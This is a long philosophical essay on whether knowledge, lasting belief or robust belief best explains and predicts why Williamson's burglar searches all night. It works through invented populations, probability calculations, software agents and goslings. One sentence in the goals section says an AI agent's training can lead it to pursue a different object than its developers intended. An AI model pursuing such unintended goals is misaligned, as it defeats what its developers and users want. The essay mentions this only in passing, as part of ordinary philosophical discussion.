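Lasting belief scores 0.99 in both versions because we assumed that belief and search end together, except for the 6 people who search without believing. Real burglars also leave because they are tired or hear a car. If 480 believers still believed at dawn but 120 of them had gone home anyway, the correlation would fall to 0.77, still well above the 0.59 for knowledge on entering.

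However, when the search begins, nobody can observe that the burglar's belief will last until dawn, and by dawn a forecaster could look to see whether she was still there. Lasting belief also only partly explains why she searched all night, because we would still want to know why the belief lasted. Williamson's answer, at least for some burglars, is that she knew, so her belief did not rest on a false premise that the search could expose.

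### Stubbornness or disguised knowledge

Logins argues that Magnus and Cohen face a dilemma about what "will survive scrutiny" means. If they mean stubbornness, they have picked the wrong state, because many people who know something would change their minds if the evidence turned against it. If they mean that the belief is secure with respect to the truth, whatever later inquiry might bring, Logins suspects they are referring to knowledge without using the word. Nagel and Aidan McGlynn have made similar replies. Logins makes the same charge against Mark Kaplan, who proposed in 2003 that confidence resilient to further information could take the place of knowledge.

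The charge of stubbornness doesn't seem to fit lasting belief. A stubborn belief would survive almost any evidence, but a lasting belief only has to survive the evidence that actually turns up. A sensible woman who saw the owner bring the diamond home, and who finds nothing all night but empty drawers, has a lasting belief and isn't stubborn. If she finds the misleading auction receipt and leaves, her belief wasn't lasting, and had we known that, we would rightly have expected her to leave. Logins says that to dispense with knowledge, we would have to show that everyone who knows in such cases also has a stubborn belief. But the question is which state correlates more closely with the search, and lasting belief could do so even if some people who know lack it.

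The accusation of disguised knowledge is harder to assess. Read literally, belief that would survive *whatever* inquiry might bring is stronger than knowledge, since inquiry can destroy knowledge. Logins himself describes a burglar who loses her knowledge when she finds signs that the owner left in a hurry and a highly reliable informant tells her that the diamond has gone. So Magnus and Cohen need a more modest kind of robustness, such as surviving the setbacks that are likely in a night's search. Can we define that from what is present at the start, without mentioning knowledge?

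We can try, using only how confident each burglar is and how that confidence is spread. Suppose two burglars enter a house, each 90% sure that it contains a diamond. The man has a tip about the bed, so he gives 88% to the diamond being under it, 2% to it being elsewhere in the house and 10% to there being none. The woman saw the owner carry the stone in but doesn't know where it went, so she gives 9% to each of ten hiding places, including under the bed. Both look under the bed, find nothing and revise their confidence by the rules of probability. His confidence that the house contains a diamond falls to 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%, while hers falls to 0.81 / 0.91, or 89%. She is still 82% sure after five empty hiding places and 47% sure after nine. If each of them goes home once their confidence drops below a quarter, he leaves after looking under the bed and she searches all ten places.

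This seems to give Magnus and Cohen what they need. A belief is robust for a given search if the person's confidence would stay high enough to keep them searching through the disappointments the search is likely to bring. This definition refers only to the person's confidence at the start and a list of possible setbacks, which can include discovering that an informant lied. An observer could learn a good deal about how robust each burglar's belief is by asking them at the door where the diamond is and how they found out.

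The definition doesn't bring knowledge back in, because someone can have either robust belief or knowledge without the other. If what the woman saw the owner carry in had been a glass copy, her confidence would be spread in the same way and she would search for just as long, without knowing that there was a diamond. A burglar might also know about the diamond from an honest but vague friend, yet be so ready to doubt him that she would go home after finding a few empty drawers.

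The definition of robustness above uses only how confident the burglars are, and the man with the bad tip can be confident of things he doesn't know. Defenders of knowledge could object to a definition that used evidence instead. Logins describes the wider programme to which Williamson's argument belongs as claiming that knowledge can define or explain other notions, including evidence. If a person's evidence consists of what she knows, any definition of robustness in terms of evidence depends on knowledge.

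The weakness of this reply is that it assumes people revise their confidence as the rules of probability require. Some people give up too early and others persist too long, and an observer can't tell which they will do from their confidence at ten o'clock. The observer also needs some idea of what is in the house to list the likely setbacks.

In the first version of the example, a sign of robustness that picked out lasting and failing beliefs equally reliably would have to be right about 74% of the time to match knowledge's correlation with the search. Of the 700 believers, 360 have a belief that lasts. Sorting the believers by whether they know classifies 520 of them correctly, or 74%: 240 who know and whose belief lasts, and 280 who don't know and whose belief gives way. If the sign were right 80% of the time, its correlation with the search would be 0.68, against 0.59 for knowledge. The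 population is invented, but in it a belief-based forecast made at the door doesn't have to come anywhere near 0.99 to do better than knowledge.

Logins also tries to explain directly why knowledge should last longer. He imagines burglars who know that there is a diamond in the house and then find modest evidence against it, such as an empty safe. Nearly all of them keep their knowledge. He pairs each with an otherwise identical burglar who has a mere true belief, and he finds it natural to think that many of these will give up. He thinks knowledge explains the search better because it survives more often.

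The problem is how Logins sets up the pairs. He suggests that the second group might fall short of knowledge because their beliefs weren't safe, meaning roughly that they formed them in a way that could easily have produced a false belief. But suppose one burglar heard about the diamond from a truthful stranger, and another heard the same words from a habitual liar who happened to be telling the truth. Both open the house's safe and find it empty. If they are otherwise alike, this gives the second burglar no more reason to give up than the first. Williamson's original burglar gave up because the search exposed his false belief about the bed. Logins's conclusion holds for people like that burglar, but not for everyone with a mere true belief.

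### Does lasting belief only accompany the search?

Logins's main objection to Kipper is that a state may merely accompany an action, as digestion accompanies an afternoon walk. He adds that people under attack are usually afraid of being hurt, but their fear doesn't cause the assault. Continuous belief is also not a feature of the situation when the burglar entered, which is what Williamson asked about.

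Logins is right that Kipper has changed the question. Logins's comparison with fear is less convincing, because removing the fear wouldn't stop the attack, whereas a burglar who stopped believing the diamond was there would very probably stop looking for it. Cohen and Levesque likewise define a persistent goal as one the agent keeps until certain beliefs change. The burglar's belief at one o'clock helps to cause the searching at two, and the belief at two helps to cause the searching at three, so lasting belief is a series of causes spread over the night.

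But searching may also help sustain the belief. A burglar who has already searched the house for four hours may be reluctant to admit that the diamond isn't there, and may go on believing partly because he is still searching. If so, the correlation between lasting belief and searching overstates how much the belief contributes. It would be hard to separate the two effects just by observing burglars, but an experimenter could do it by convincing some of them at midnight that the diamond had gone.

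Logins also objects that Kipper's method rules out too many explanations. If we always prefer the state that correlates best with the action, we will prefer a state held throughout the action to any state held only at its start. This would rule out explaining the search by what the burglar believed, wanted or intended on entering, as well as by what he knew, and we do want to give such explanations. In the first version of the example, lasting belief (0.99) is further ahead of belief on entering (0.47) than of knowledge on entering (0.59).

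This is a good objection to concluding that initial knowledge explains nothing, but it doesn't favor knowledge over belief. If we again allow initial states as explanations, we must allow all of them, so knowledge on entering has to compete with belief on entering and with any signs of robustness the person shows at that point.

Kipper concedes that Williamson's explanation is better than explanations by belief if we consider only facts that obtain before the action. This seems too generous as a general rule. When false believers in the example have a 0.7 chance of searching all night, plain belief on entering correlates with the search at 0.56 and knowledge at 0.47, and both states obtain before the search begins. A forecaster who could also see how each burglar's confidence was spread might predict better than either. Which initial state predicts best depends on the population, so Kipper's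 concession holds only for some populations.

### Strengthening an explanation without being a cause

Kipper also denies that the concession helps Williamson to show that knowledge is a mental state. Steglich-Petersen (2005) had reached a similar verdict in *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*. He accepts that knowledge is sometimes essential to the power of a causal explanation of what someone did. But he argues that this doesn't establish that knowledge itself is a causal factor, and so doesn't support Williamson's claim that knowing is a state of mind.

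Suppose a bridge survives a storm and an engineer explains that it met the building code. This is a better explanation than "it was made of steel", since plenty of steel bridges fall down. But the thickness of the girders and the quality of the welds held the bridge up, and "it met the code" is a short way of saying that these were adequate. "She knew that there was a diamond" might work in the same way. It implies that her reasons contained no false premise that the search could expose, but her beliefs and memories keep her searching.

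Williamson's supporters can answer that many accepted causes also work through a more detailed factor. We count undercooking chicken as a cause of a man's illness, for example, even though particular bacteria did the damage. If only the most detailed factor counted as a cause, belief would not count either, because there is always a more detailed factor in the brain.

Logins sides with Williamson on causation, but his own objection to Kipper, that correlation isn't enough for causal explanation, makes their position harder to defend. If he is right, a correlation between a burglar's knowledge on entering and how long she searches doesn't show that the knowledge explains the search. Nor does the fact that the knowledge comes first, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. To show that knowledge itself makes a difference, a defender would have to change whether the burglar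 knows while keeping her beliefs, confidence and reasons the same, and then show that she searches for longer when she knows.

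## The reply that internal states are enough

Many philosophers expect a burglar with the same beliefs, confidence and reasons to search for just as long whether or not she knows that there is a diamond. On their view, what her body does depends on its internal condition and on whatever acts on it during the night, and knowledge isn't a further influence. Magnus and Cohen wanted to explain the search by lasting belief instead of knowledge. Defenders of internal states go further, because their argument also counts against explanations that use world-involving beliefs, such as the belief that there are tigers.

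### Causes act where they are

This expectation comes from a view about causes that Colin McGinn stated in 1989, in a passage that Magnus and Cohen quote: "what happens at the causal nexus is local, proximate and intrinsic". He thought this was as true of brains as of billiard balls. A ball rolls as it does because of its weight and the way another ball strikes it. Having once belonged to a champion makes no difference, unless the champion left a scratch on it.

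Magnus and Cohen apply this to psychology. We explain people's actions using causal generalisations, for example that people who want something and think it is nearby tend to look for it. Such generalisations group people by their causal powers, meaning what they are able to bring about. Causal powers are intrinsic, or at least have an intrinsic basis, so the properties that psychologists cite should depend only on what is inside people's heads. Whether someone knows that there is a diamond in a house depends partly on the house, so knowledge isn't such a property.

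Williamson traces one motive for internalism to the ideas that genuine states have effects and that mental states have effects only if they are narrow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Knowledge and Its Limits* reproduces the passage. He rejects the second idea. Those who accept it can still say that a belief has effects through its representation in the head, and that knowledge could have effects through the belief it involves. But Magnus and Cohen say that explaining an action by knowledge is then a longer way of explaining it by belief, and that it covers fewer cases.

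Logins quotes an example from a 2017 paper by Smith that fits the causal argument well. A man knows that his local fishmonger has a blue shopfront. While he is abroad, someone paints it red. He no longer knows that it is blue, but he hasn't heard about the change and will go on telling people that it is blue until he comes home and sees it. Smith counts this against treating knowledge as a mental state. Logins replies that if the man regrets that the shopfront is still blue, his regret also ends when it is painted, and few people would deny that regret is a mental state. This may be a good defence of calling knowledge mental, but it doesn't show that knowledge helps predict behaviour, since the man does nothing differently when either state ends.

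Jerry Fodor's version of the argument, in the 1980 paper that John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, uses a computer instead of a billiard ball. Fodor pictures the mind as a machine with a working memory that it can read and rewrite. Devices he calls oracles act as its senses by writing information about the surroundings into this memory. The surroundings can affect the computation only through the form of what the oracles write. An oracle might be a faithful instrument or a typewriter operated by a demon trying to deceive the machine, but if the two write the same symbols, the machine carries on in the same way.

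Fodor's example was a program by Terry Winograd that carried out instructions and answered questions about a small world of blocks. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the computer's memory so that the data were what they would have been if the blocks had been real. Fodor concluded that all the program's beliefs were false and that this made no difference to what it did.

He also argued that bringing the world into a description can make it worse for prediction. Suppose John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If that is how he thinks of her, he will probably call on his neighbour. But if he believes she is in Latvia when she has in fact moved in next door, he won't ring her bell, even though the girl next door is the person he wants to meet. So to predict what John will do, we need to know how he represents her. This is surely right, but the facts about where she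 lives can still help us predict what happens. If John thinks of her as the girl next door and she moved out yesterday, he will ring the bell and fail to meet her.

In *Belief and Knowledge*, a post on the Brains blog about his 2025 book, Peter Carruthers argues from scientific practice. He says cognitive scientists have no use for a concept of seeing or remembering that applies only when the result is correct. They study the processes that produce visual states and memories, whether or not the results are accurate. Almost all of them also assume that the mind computes over representations. A representation's accuracy depends on its relation to the world, which can vary while the computation stays the same. Carruthers concludes that a mental state that must be correct, as knowledge supposedly must, is inconsistent with a core commitment of cognitive science.

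According to Logins, Nagel has suggested that psychologists who study children, animals and social life commonly treat knowledge as a mental state. Much of that work, though, concerns how people and animals attribute knowledge to one another, and Carruthers says his objection is to the state that the concept of knowledge picks out, not to the concept. He also makes a concession that matters for forecasting, which is that scientists may have to assume that perception and memory are generally reliable when they explain how these processes work.

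### Duplicates and missing diamonds

Molyneux (2007), in *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, argued that world-involving mental states are causally inert. Logins describes two of his cases, which change the burglar's relation to the world but not the physical condition of his body. In the first, an exact physical duplicate replaces the burglar before he reaches the house. Logins compares the duplicate to Donald Davidson's swampman, an imaginary physical copy of a living man that forms by chance. The duplicate doesn't know that there is a diamond in the house because he has no thoughts about that particular house. In the second, someone removes the diamond just before the original burglar arrives, and he doesn't find out. Molyneux holds that both men would ransack the house all night, just as Williamson's burglar does. He argues that if knowledge explains what the burglar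 does, it ought to explain the similar actions of similar burglars, and he calls its failure to do so "a disturbing indicator".

The duplicate is a problem for explanations by ordinary belief as well as by knowledge. If the duplicate can't think about that house, he can't believe that there is a diamond in it, yet he searches. Anyone who wants to explain the search by belief should therefore prefer the case of the missing diamond, where the burglar has the same belief as before and the only difference is that it is false.

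In a 2009 post on the blog *The Space of Reasons*, Archer described a burglar whose belief that there is a diamond in the house is false because of an extremely improbable quantum event. He is as convinced as Williamson's burglar and behaves in the same way. Archer concluded that we can predict and explain what either man does from his conviction, and that calling one of them a knower adds, if anything, only that he was justified in acting as he did.

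Another blogger, Holmen, objected that this is like denying that Shakespeare wrote *Macbeth* on the ground that Marlowe could have written it. Other things might have caused the search, but in Williamson's story the cause was knowledge. Archer answered that his point was purely negative. Natural selection can explain the complexity of living things, which undermines the argument that only a designer could explain it but doesn't prove that there is no designer. In the same way, if conviction can explain the search, Williamson hasn't shown that we need knowledge to explain it.

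Archer could have added that if Marlowe writes the play, the author is a different person, whereas when the diamond vanishes through a quantum event, the same man with the same brain opens the same drawers. That makes the burglar case more like a controlled experiment. But Archer's own substitute, the burglar's level of conviction, is too simple. It doesn't predict the search, since two burglars who are equally sure the diamond is there may have spread their confidence over different numbers of hiding places. A fuller account of the burglar's internal state might predict it.

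Logins accepts that knowledge can't explain every search of this kind, but says this is the wrong sort of generality to ask for. Defenders of knowledge claim only that it explains some actions, and that we should recognise it in addition to belief. In the same way, undercooked chicken can explain why one man is ill even though a bad oyster made his neighbour ill. To win the argument, Logins thinks, an opponent would have to show that an internal state explains persistence across a wide range of cases and that people who lack that state don't persist, and also explain why it seems so natural to credit knowledge.

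His demand for a named internal state is fair, since Molyneux's cases don't identify one, and a belief robust enough to survive the likely setbacks is at best a candidate. But Logins suggests in passing that the appearance of knowledge might explain what the other two burglars do, and Williamson's burglar has that appearance too. If it is enough to keep the others searching all night, we need a reason to think it isn't enough in his case, and Logins doesn't give one.

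The opponent can also explain why we credit knowledge, using an experiment that Logins himself reports. In 2017, John Turri asked people whether a woman called Laurie would say that Josh was in the apartment, whether she believed that he was, and whether she knew it. People's answers about what Laurie would say were more closely related to their answers about what she knew than to those about what she believed. In a second experiment, people judging what someone knew predicted behaviour faster. Turri suggests that we rely on knowledge by default because judgements about belief are slower and more complex. Logins takes findings like these as tentative support for knowledge. But nobody could check whether the predictions about Laurie were right, because she is fictional.

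### The starting state and what comes in afterwards

The causal argument also yields a result about prediction. Let S be the burglar's complete internal state when she enters the house, and let I be everything that reaches her from outside during the night, in order. If anything inside her happens by pure chance, we can add it to the list in I. Let K be the fact that she knew, on entering, that there was a diamond, and let A be any description of her bodily movements up to dawn. Her starting state and the first input settle her first movement and the state she is in next. That state and the second input settle what follows, and so on through the night. Therefore:

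P(A | S, I, K) = P(A | S, I)

Once we have S and I in full, learning that she knew doesn't improve our forecast. Neither does learning whether her belief was true, who told her about the diamond, or anything else that might separate knowledge from belief.

If we had a complete account of the burglar's brain and of everything that reached it, learning that she believed there was a diamond wouldn't improve the forecast either. So the equation alone is no reason to prefer belief to knowledge as a rough predictor. S is also open to Williamson's complaint that a complete physical description is too specific to explain well. Drayson mentions Molyneux's answer that it may be worth losing one explanatory virtue to gain another.

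Nobody can write down S and I for a person, but an engineer often can for a software agent. The next step of an agent built on a language model depends on the model's trained weights, the agent's instructions, the record of the task so far and whatever its tools return. An engineer can save all this, start any number of copies from the same point and control what each one receives.

Suppose an agent is looking for a signed contract in one of forty folders and has just read a register that lists the contract. An engineer saves the agent's state and starts two copies from it. She leaves the contract in folder 23 for the first copy, but deletes it for the second before that copy opens any folder, just as someone removed the diamond in Molyneux's example. If she reuses the same random numbers, the two copies take identical steps until they open folder 23. She can then give the second copy a recording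 of what the first found there, and it will report a contract that no longer exists, much as Winograd's program reported on blocks that did not exist.

The two runs match because of how computers work, so the engineer learns more by altering the inputs. She could give one copy five empty folders, another twenty, and a third a message from a colleague saying that the contract is lost, and note when each copy gives up. By repeating this, she could measure how persistent the agent is from that starting state without asking whether it knows that the contract exists.

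She does have to decide what counts as the agent. An example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which Drayson discusses, raises the same issue for people. Otto has memory problems and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to the museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A physical duplicate of Otto without the notebook would not get there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and so part of his belief was in the notebook. Many software agents also keep notes in files, and a copy without those files may behave quite differently. For the screening-off argument, it doesn't matter whether we count the notes as part of the agent's state or as input it receives by reading them, as long as we include them.

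### What a forecaster has at the start

A forecaster who watches the burglar go in at ten o'clock doesn't have I, because most of it hasn't happened yet. He has to estimate it. If we add up over every sequence of inputs i that she might receive, his forecast is:

P(A | S, K) = Σ P(A | S, i) × P(i | S, K)

The first factor on the right is how the burglar would respond to a given night, and knowledge doesn't appear in it. The second is how likely such a night is, which can depend on whether she knows. Jackson points out in *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* that knowing requires both the right internal state and the right environment. Someone in a deep coma knows nothing, and nobody knows that all swans are white, because some are black. So a forecaster who already knows the burglar's complete internal state would learn something about the house by learning that she knows.

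Locality doesn't rule this out. A vending machine responds to the paper and ink of a banknote, so a perfect forgery works as well as a real note. But if you plan to keep a note, knowing that it is genuine is still useful, because a bank may later check its serial number.

Suppose, for example, that the diamond is too well hidden for anyone to find in one night. Our burglar will search until dawn unless she sees signs that someone has taken it, such as an open safe and a half-packed suitcase. These signs appear in 5% of houses that still hold their diamond and 40% of houses that have just lost it. Two burglars in the same internal state enter two houses, one of each kind. The one who knows the diamond is there has a 95% chance of searching all night, and the one whose belief has just become false has a 60% chance. If the two kinds of house are equally common, a forecaster who is told only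 the burglars' internal state should give each a 77.5% chance. If he learns that one of them knows, he can raise his estimate for her to 95%. If he then learns whether she will see the signs, he can be certain whether she will search all night, and learning that she knows no longer improves his forecast.

The truth of the belief helped him there, and a lucky true belief would have done as well. The source of a belief can matter too. Suppose two burglars in the same internal state remember the same tip, that there is a diamond in the house, the owner lives alone and the clock on the stairs has stopped. One heard this from a friend who has visited the house, and the other from a man who made everything up and happened to be right about the diamond. The second burglar hears two voices upstairs and a ticking clock, and begins to wonder whether there is a diamond. The reliability that Carruthers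 allows into cognitive science is therefore useful to a forecaster, because later inputs will usually agree with a belief that came from a source that is usually right.

The engineer with the forty folders faces the same limit. She can run a thousand copies of the agent before giving it a real job, but she has to choose their inputs. If she fills the test folders as though the register were accurate, she is already assuming in her forecast that the agent's information is true. If the real register is out of date, the agent may receive inputs that none of the copies received.

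An internalist can accept all of this. The forecaster is using the burglar's knowledge as a sign of what the house is like. He could use facts about the house directly if he had them, but in practice he may not have them. Someone who hears from a reliable friend that the burglar knows there is a diamond learns about both the burglar and the house, even if he doesn't know where she got her information.

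### The burglar who finds the diamond

Williamson's comparison looks different when the two burglars have the same internal state. His man with the bad tip looks under the bed, finds nothing and goes home. An exact duplicate of this man could be in a house where the diamond is under the bed, with a tip from someone who saw it there. The duplicate knows that there is a diamond in the house. He looks under the bed and soon leaves with the diamond. A burglar who knows this and searches all night must have started in a different internal state, perhaps with no particular hiding place in mind.

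The woman who spread her confidence evenly over ten hiding places is like that, and she would open all ten before giving up. Suppose she saw the owner carry in what looked like a diamond, and consider three possible houses in which her internal state is exactly the same. In the first, the diamond is in one of the ten places. In the second, someone removed it just before she came. In the third, the owner was carrying a glass copy, which is now in one of the ten places, and a real diamond she has never heard of is in another. She can't tell glass from diamond, so she takes whichever she finds first and leaves. Every arrangement is equally likely.

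| House | State on entering | Places opened, on average | Chance of opening all ten | Chance of leaving with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is still there | Knows | 5.5 | 10% | 100% |
| Someone has removed it | Has a false belief | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| A glass copy and another diamond | Has a mere true belief | 3.7 | 0% | 50% |

We can predict how long she will search much better if we know which house she is in, even though her internal state is the same in all three. But between the first two houses, knowledge predicts the shorter search. If those two houses are equally common, the correlation between knowing and opening all ten places is about −0.90. The correlation would be positive if the diamond were too well hidden for her to find and its removal often left traces, as in the earlier example, where the burglar who knew was more likely to stay until dawn. So whether knowledge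 goes with a longer or a shorter search depends on how hard the diamond is to find and on the mix of burglars. Williamson's burglar ransacked the house all night, which suggests that his diamond was hard to find.

Perhaps how long she searches matters less than whether she keeps her goal. After five empty places she carries on, whether the diamond is in the sixth place or in someone else's pocket. If we specify how many setbacks she has met, and that they were the same in each house, her internal state is enough to predict whether she carries on. Knowledge does help to predict how the search will end. In the first house she stops because she believes that she has the diamond, and in the second because she believes that she never will. These are the two reasons for which Cohen and Levesque allow a persistent goal to be dropped. In the third house she believes that she has succeeded, and half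 the time she is wrong.

When we predict success, her internal state alone doesn't distinguish the houses, since it is the same in all of them while her chances are 100%, 0% and 50%. Even a full record of her inputs may not be enough. In both the first house and the third, she could open three empty places, find a stone in the fourth and have exactly the same experiences, yet be holding a diamond in one house and a piece of glass in the other. The screening-off argument applies to her movements, but "leaves with a diamond" describes more than her movements. Logins suggests in a note that defenders of knowledge should talk about accomplishments, such as finding the diamond, because the intuition that nothing less than knowledge will do is even stronger there.

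In a footnote to the paper that Haugeland reprinted, Fodor says that we can't expect a theory of mental causes to explain an act under every true description of it. A psychologist might explain why Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, but not why she insults her future husband, though both describe the same act. An internalist can treat "leaves with a diamond" in the same way, as a description that depends partly on facts outside the burglar's mind.

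That is a reasonable division of labour for a psychologist, but someone who hires an agent to find a contract wants the contract, so she cares about the description that the internalist sets aside. In the three houses, knowledge predicts success better than mere true belief because the woman in the third house may find the copy first. But the burglar who mistook a dentist for a duchess is looking for a diamond that is there, with no glass copy to mislead him, so he will find it as often as a burglar who knew about it and searched in the same way.

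## Goals fixed by the world and agents that track them

Someone who hires an agent to find a contract describes its goal by naming something outside the agent. We describe animals the same way. Goslings become attached to the first large moving thing they see after hatching, usually their mother, and follow it. So we say a gosling is trying to stay close to its mother, and use this to predict where it will go.

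### Object, history and contact

This description involves the world outside the gosling in three ways. First, the goal is to be near a particular goose, its mother. If a farmer has swapped her for a lookalike, the gosling fails whether or not it notices. Second, the gosling's goal comes from its history. If the farmer had been standing over the nest, the gosling would now be following the farmer. Third, the gosling can see its mother now, so when she turns towards the pond, it turns too.

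Either of these can occur without the other. If the mother walks behind some reeds, the gosling's goal keeps the same object and history, but the gosling has lost contact with her and may run the wrong way. If an exact physical copy of the gosling came into being by chance on the same spot, it would have no history with the goose, but it could see her and would follow her.

The object, the history and contact also help with different predictions. From the object, we know what would count as success. The history is useful if we can't examine the gosling's brain, because we can use it to predict which goose the gosling will follow. With a full description of the brain, the history would add nothing to our forecast of the gosling's next steps, just as a burglar's knowledge adds nothing once we know her internal state and everything that reaches her. Contact is the most useful for predicting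 where the gosling will be in ten minutes, because we can watch its mother. We couldn't predict this from the gosling's brain alone, because it doesn't determine where the mother goes.

We can describe an AI agent in the same three ways. Its history includes its training, which can lead it to pursue a different object from the one its developers intended.

### Attempts and intentional actions

An internalist can say that contact is a fact about the gosling's surroundings and not part of its psychology. Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*, argues that this division leaves psychologists with very little to explain. Suppose Alice sees a red light and stops her car. Her beliefs and desires don't guarantee that she stops, because the brakes might fail. Nor do they guarantee that she presses the pedal, which might be stuck, or that she moves her leg, because someone might have glued her shoe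 to the floor. On this division, psychologists can explain only why she *tried* to stop.

We could instead add the facts about the car to Alice's beliefs and desires. Gibbons objects that psychologists would then have to know how everything works. To find a law that anyone in a certain mental state and setting will perform a weld, they would need to know everything that can go wrong with a weld. It is much simpler to say that the welder's beliefs about how to weld are true, which rules out a clogged torch and every other obstacle without listing them. He also describes Marcia and Greg, who stop at red lights to avoid a ticket, Marcia by squeezing a lever on a motorcycle and Greg by pressing a pedal in a station wagon. An explanation that mentions pedals covers only Greg, whereas "they had true beliefs about how to stop" covers both.

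So far this is an argument for including truth, and a lucky true belief would be enough. To argue for knowledge, Gibbons describes Cindy, who wrongly thinks that someone has rigged a lottery in her favour. She buys a ticket, expecting to win, and wins by pure luck. She had a true belief that she would win, but she didn't win intentionally. If someone really had rigged the lottery and Cindy knew it, she would have won intentionally.

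Gibbons connects this with prediction, since we expect someone who did something on purpose to be more likely to do it again than someone who did it by accident. The difference can be large, as in Cindy's case. Suppose that after winning last week she plays again next week, just as confident as before. She will win again if she knows that the lottery is rigged and it stays rigged, but her chance is one in a million if the lottery is fair. Her internal state could be the same in either case.

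He also answers the claim that causes must be intrinsic. A pool table in a bar keeps pocketed balls until someone pays for another game, but it returns the white ball. Suppose this happens because only the white ball is heavy enough to trigger a spring inside the table. On the moon the ball would have the same mass but would be too light to trigger the spring. So the table returns the ball because of its weight, which depends on the planet as well as on the ball. This seems to show that a cause need not be intrinsic. But gravity acts on the ball at the spring, while the event that makes Cindy's belief knowledge may have happened weeks ago in an office she has never visited. The pool table is therefore no counterexample to McGinn's further requirement that causes be local and proximate.

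Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, also opposes the view that success falls outside psychology. If the attempt were the only mental part of an action, she argues, then anyone who succeeded in what they attempted would have done it intentionally. She adapts one of Gibbons's examples to show that this is false. Mary plants a bomb in her uncle's house and presses a button on a remote control. A security agency's satellite intercepts the signal and sends her uncle a warning, which happens to be on the frequency that sets off the bomb. Mary tried to kill her uncle and did, by pressing the button as planned, but she didn't kill him intentionally. Pavese concludes that intentional action requires something mental besides the attempt, and that Mary lacked knowledge that her plan would work.

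An internalist can reply that "intentionally" partly describes how an attempt led to its result, and needn't describe anything further in the person's mind. In the same way, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, though the sun is not part of the skin.

Pavese also discusses an objection from Yuri Cath, who denies that intentional action requires knowledge. In his example, Bob learns to fly in a simulator. His instructor is an impostor who means to give him bad advice and has fitted the controls with a randomising device. By chance the device makes no difference, and the impostor is so incompetent that all his advice is correct. Joe learns the same things from a real instructor. Bob would land a real plane as often as Joe, and Cath thinks he would do it intentionally, even though his beliefs about how to fly aren't knowledge.

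Pavese answers that Bob's landings wouldn't be under his control. She argues that a success is too lucky to be intentional if the person would have tried and failed in many situations very similar to the actual one. Bob's beliefs about flying are true only by luck, so in many similar situations they are false and he fails.

Whoever is right about "intentionally", an airline should expect Bob to land as often as Joe. Bob was lucky in the simulator, since he would have formed false beliefs if the device or the impostor had behaved differently, but he doesn't need that luck again. Cindy would need new luck every week. So a lucky success is hard to repeat only if the luck has to happen again. To predict future success, we need to know whether the person's beliefs will still fit the facts.

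### The diamond that moves

In 1981, Robert Nozick defined knowledge as true belief that tracks the fact. Roughly, a true belief tracks a fact if the person would not have held it had it been false, and would still have held it had circumstances been slightly different but the belief still true.

Bob's beliefs about flying don't track the facts, because he would have believed the impostor's advice even if it had been wrong. This does him no harm, since the right way to land a plane doesn't change from day to day. But if the facts keep changing, someone whose beliefs don't change with them will soon be wrong.

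Suppose thieves have stolen a diamond, and each hour there is a 0.2 chance that they move it to a new hiding place. They never use the same place twice. At noon an investigator learns that the diamond is in a flat on Mill Lane, and after that she hears nothing. By five o'clock the chance that it is still there is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

A second investigator has no idea at noon where the diamond is, but from one o'clock she has a receiver that picks up a transmitter hidden in the diamond's case. She needs an hour to get anywhere in the city, so her information is always an hour old when she arrives. The table compares the two investigators' chances of finding the diamond where they go.

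| Time of arrival | Knew the place at noon, heard nothing since | Has a receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | 51% | 80% |
| 5 pm | 33% | 80% |
| 10 pm | 11% | 80% |
| Noon the next day | 0.5% | 80% |

Unlike the first investigator, who has nowhere else to go, the second can check the receiver and set out again if she arrives too late. She will need 1.25 journeys on average.

Now suppose there are many investigators. Half of them knew the hiding place at noon, and half of those who knew it and half of those who didn't have receivers. If they all arrive somewhere at five o'clock, and those with neither the knowledge nor a receiver never find the diamond, success has a correlation of 0.16 with having known the hiding place at noon and 0.64 with having a receiver.

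This limits Williamson's claim about what a person knows at the start. His burglar knew something that stayed true all night, and the knowledge would have been a much poorer guide if it had been likely to change. A defender of Williamson could say that the investigator with the receiver also has knowledge, only later. She learns where the diamond was an hour ago, but it is less clear that she knows where it is now, because there is a one in five chance that it has gone. Pavese could answer this, since she holds that people can act on knowledge of probabilities. Her example, from Donald Davidson, is a man who presses hard with his pen to sign a stack of carbon copies at once, doubting that it will work. He may still know that it is likely enough to work. In the same way, the investigator may know that the diamond is probably still where the receiver showed it.

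But when she switched on the receiver at one o'clock, the best sign that she would succeed was her link to the diamond. This link isn't an internal state. If the thieves had already found the transmitter and tied it to a dog, she and her receiver would be in exactly the same condition, and she would chase the dog around the city with the same determination.

Tracking can also end a search early. If the police recover the diamond at three, the investigator with the receiver sees it arrive at the police station and goes home, while the one who has heard nothing may go on searching half the night.

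### Persistence with an outside source

An agent may also keep returning to its course because of how its surroundings are arranged. Some bacteria swim towards sugar. A bacterium can't detect distant sugar, but it can sense whether the concentration is rising or falling as it swims, and it changes direction more often when the concentration falls. If a current sweeps it sideways, it soon heads for the sugar again, because the concentration still rises in that direction. A map of the sugar would be more useful than a detailed description of the bacterium for predicting where it will end up. In a dish where the sugar is evenly spread, the same bacterium wanders.

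An internalist can point out that a bacterium without the right receptors would drift aimlessly in either dish. So which description predicts better depends on what varies. We need to know about the receptors when we compare many strains in one dish, and about the sugar when we compare one strain across many dishes.

### What an adaptable agent must contain

The investigator's receiver shows where the diamond was an hour ago, but to decide whether to set out she also needs some idea of how often the thieves move it. Researchers would call that idea part of a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term is ambiguous and covers things as different as video generators and learned simulators. Here it means information inside an agent from which we could predict the effects of its actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two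 theorems about whether a capable agent must have such information.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of variables that influence each other. Someone may change the environment from outside, for example by moving an object or fixing the value of a variable, and the agent is told what has changed. Suppose the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows the agent's goal could then work out, from its decisions alone, how all the variables that affect its performance influence each other, and with what probabilities.

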